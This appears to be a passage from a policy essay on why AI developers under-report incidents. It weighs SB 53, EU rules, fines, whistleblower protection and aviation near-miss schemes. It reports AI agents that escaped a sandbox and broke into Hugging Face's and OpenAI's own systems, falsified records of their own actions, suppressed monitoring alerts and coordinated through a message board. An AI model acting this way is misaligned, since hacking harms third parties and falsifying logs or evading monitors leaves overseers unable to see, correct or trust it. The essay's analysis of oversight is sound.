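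KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. This is probably too strong, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not whether agents would deceive the company.

The evidence of deception also became stronger after officials had reached their conclusion. On 10 August a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". On 26 August METR reported that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated contained small falsifications. Arnold and Llerena had already pointed out in July that the law makes a report depend on facts that often emerge only from the investigation the report is supposed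 to start.

Even a mandatory report would have given the state little information. According to Counsel Stack, a legal database, the reporting form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The report goes to the state, not the public, and KQED notes that silence from other developers therefore proves nothing. At the August hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

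European rules fit the break-in better. METR lists OpenAI among the companies that signed the code, and an attack on another company's servers looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. If so, OpenAI had to report it within five days of learning that its models were involved, or by about 25 July. However, the Act covers models on the European market, and OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage, so lawyers could also dispute whether these rules apply. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had spoken to law enforcement and other government authorities, without saying which.

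The state laws may soon change. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the incident. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September to develop AI safety regulations. But a draft US Senate bill would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

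### Who may blow the whistle

An employee who thinks her leaders are hiding an incident can report it herself, and SB 53 gives her some protection. Luskin (2025) says the law requires notices telling staff their rights and a secure internal channel for raising concerns. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that it protects people who warn a regulator or their employer that a catastrophic risk endangers the public, or who report violations of the law to them.

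But the protection is narrow. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments made fewer people eligible. The law protects employees responsible for addressing critical safety incidents, a group that Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* calls ambiguously defined. The danger they report must also have the potential to cause more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage.

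If someone on the team that saw the message board in May had wanted to warn the state, she would have been protected only if she had the right job and good reason to believe that agents passing notes to each other could lead to a catastrophe. That claim might have sounded plausible two months later, but in May it would have been bold. By contrast, China's 2025 disease law would protect a doctor who gave such an early warning.

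### What a million-dollar fine is worth

SB 53 sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Under the earlier formula, a company conceals an incident when the expected penalty for hiding it (p × K) is less than the cost of reporting it (C).

If a developer hides a reportable incident and has a one-in-five chance of being exposed and fined the maximum of 1 million dollars, its expected fine is 200,000 dollars. The law's stricter rules apply to developers with revenue above 500 million dollars a year. A company with that revenue takes in 200,000 dollars in about three and a half hours, and the full 1 million in less than a day. A report that delayed a major release by a week would probably cost it far more, so the fine alone would not persuade it to report.

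The maximum European fine is much larger. For a developer with a turnover of 10 billion euros, 3 per cent is 300 million. With the same odds of exposure, the expected fine is 60 million, which could outweigh the cost of a short delay if the Commission were willing to impose the maximum.

The formula should also include liabilities that aren't in any reporting law. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. He calls the company a public nuisance and wants a court to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking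 risks*). OpenAI says that he has singled it out for a problem that every major developer has found, and that it has been open about the incident. No court has ruled on these claims.

The effect of such a suit on the next developer depends on what the court punishes. If OpenAI loses because its promises about safety were false, K goes up, and developers have more reason to be honest. If it loses because its agents attacked another company, C also goes up, since a developer that reports a similar attack would risk the same suit. Bonta's complaint makes both kinds of accusation, much as the Party's orders of April 2003 punished both outbreaks and their concealment.

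Bonta also relies on OpenAI's own publications, citing its October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research paper on how hard capable models are to supervise. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that while reporting remains voluntary, companies that share information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. A lawyer at a rival company could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to publish such findings. Still, OpenAI could hardly have avoided an investigation once Hugging Face had described the attack. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed similar incidents of their own within days of OpenAI's announcement, but that was before the suit, and nobody knows yet whether they would do it again.

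### Injured carpenters and near misses in the air

In other industries, workers can lose a bonus by reporting an injury. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) estimated in 2012 that a quarter of American manufacturers rewarded workers for low injury counts. Critics say, plausibly, that workers then hide injuries to protect the bonus. However, GAO found only two studies of how such programmes affected reporting, and neither detected an effect.

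Punishment has clearer effects. Hester Lipscomb and colleagues (2013) surveyed about a thousand apprentice carpenters. They too found little sign that prizes mattered, but workers reported injuries about half as often where employers disciplined people for getting hurt. Glenn Pransky and colleagues (1999) questioned workers at three plants whose managers aimed for zero reported injuries. Fewer than 5 per cent had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, while 30 per cent had missed work or needed lighter duties because of one. These were small surveys that relied on workers' own accounts, but they suggest that a developer which disciplined teams for incidents would soon have very few on record. A modest bonus for a year without reported incidents might do less harm than people assume.

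US aviation instead encourages pilots to report their mistakes by limiting the penalties. In December 1974 an airliner crashed into a hill near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly survived the same misunderstanding. That airline warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of such near misses and removed the names. A pilot who reports his own unintentional violation within ten days normally escapes a fine or a suspended licence. The immunity doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and the aviation regulator can still record the violation.

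In 2001 Denmark passed a law that made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and protected them from punishment for reporting, but made it an offence not to report. The country's air traffic control company had received about 15 reports in the previous year, and it received 980 in the first year of the new system. The law lowered C and raised K in the formula at the same time, so it is unclear which mattered more. Some of the increase must have come from minor events that nobody had previously thought worth writing down. But an increase of that size is hard to explain unless controllers had been leaving many incidents unreported.

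A similar scheme would probably work well inside a developer, where an engineer could report a near miss without her name reaching the manager who decides her bonus. It would work less well between developers and a regulator. Thousands of pilots fly the same routes, so removing a pilot's name from a report hides who wrote it. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and anyone in the industry could guess which one had lost control of a thousand agents. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine several reports into one, which might help with minor incidents. Immunity is also harder to defend for a company than for a pilot, because the victims of a hack may want compensation.

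### How far a developer's staff resemble cadres

An AI engineer who falls out with her manager can often work for a competitor within weeks, whereas a Chinese cadre had one employer for life and could not easily recover from a missed promotion. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that one reason for leaving to found a security firm was the difficulty of defending against models that hack their way through a company's own systems. AI employees can also make public demands, which officials in Guangdong could not. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a public letter asking for slower development, according to Mission Local.

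Employees can speak about AI in general more easily than they can disclose a particular incident, though. Confidentiality agreements cover what they see at work, and until May 2024 OpenAI also asked departing staff to promise never to criticize the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the demand after journalists reported it. SB 53 protects employees who warn a regulator or their employer, but not those who warn a newspaper. Several people at OpenAI knew of the agents' message board in May and June, and apparently none of them told the press.

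The theory of career incentives applies best to what employees tell their leaders, because the leaders decide their pay and promotion. It applies less well to what a company tells its regulator, because a regulator such as California's Office of Emergency Services cannot promote or dismiss a chief executive. A developer deciding what to tell the state is more like China's government deciding what to tell WHO. Both have trade and a reputation to protect, and both deal with a body that has little power to compel an answer. Better protection for employees would therefore not be enough to get more reports from companies. Regulators would also have to change the legal and commercial consequences that companies face.

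Outsiders can also expose a developer in ways that were rare in China in 2003. Hugging Face found the intruder itself and announced it without asking anyone's permission. Rivals demanded an explanation, and a state sued OpenAI. These checks worked because the agents had damaged somebody else's property. On 19 July, agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems, where no customer or competitor could have noticed. OpenAI owned the records of that intrusion, and the public knows about it because the company chose to publish an account.
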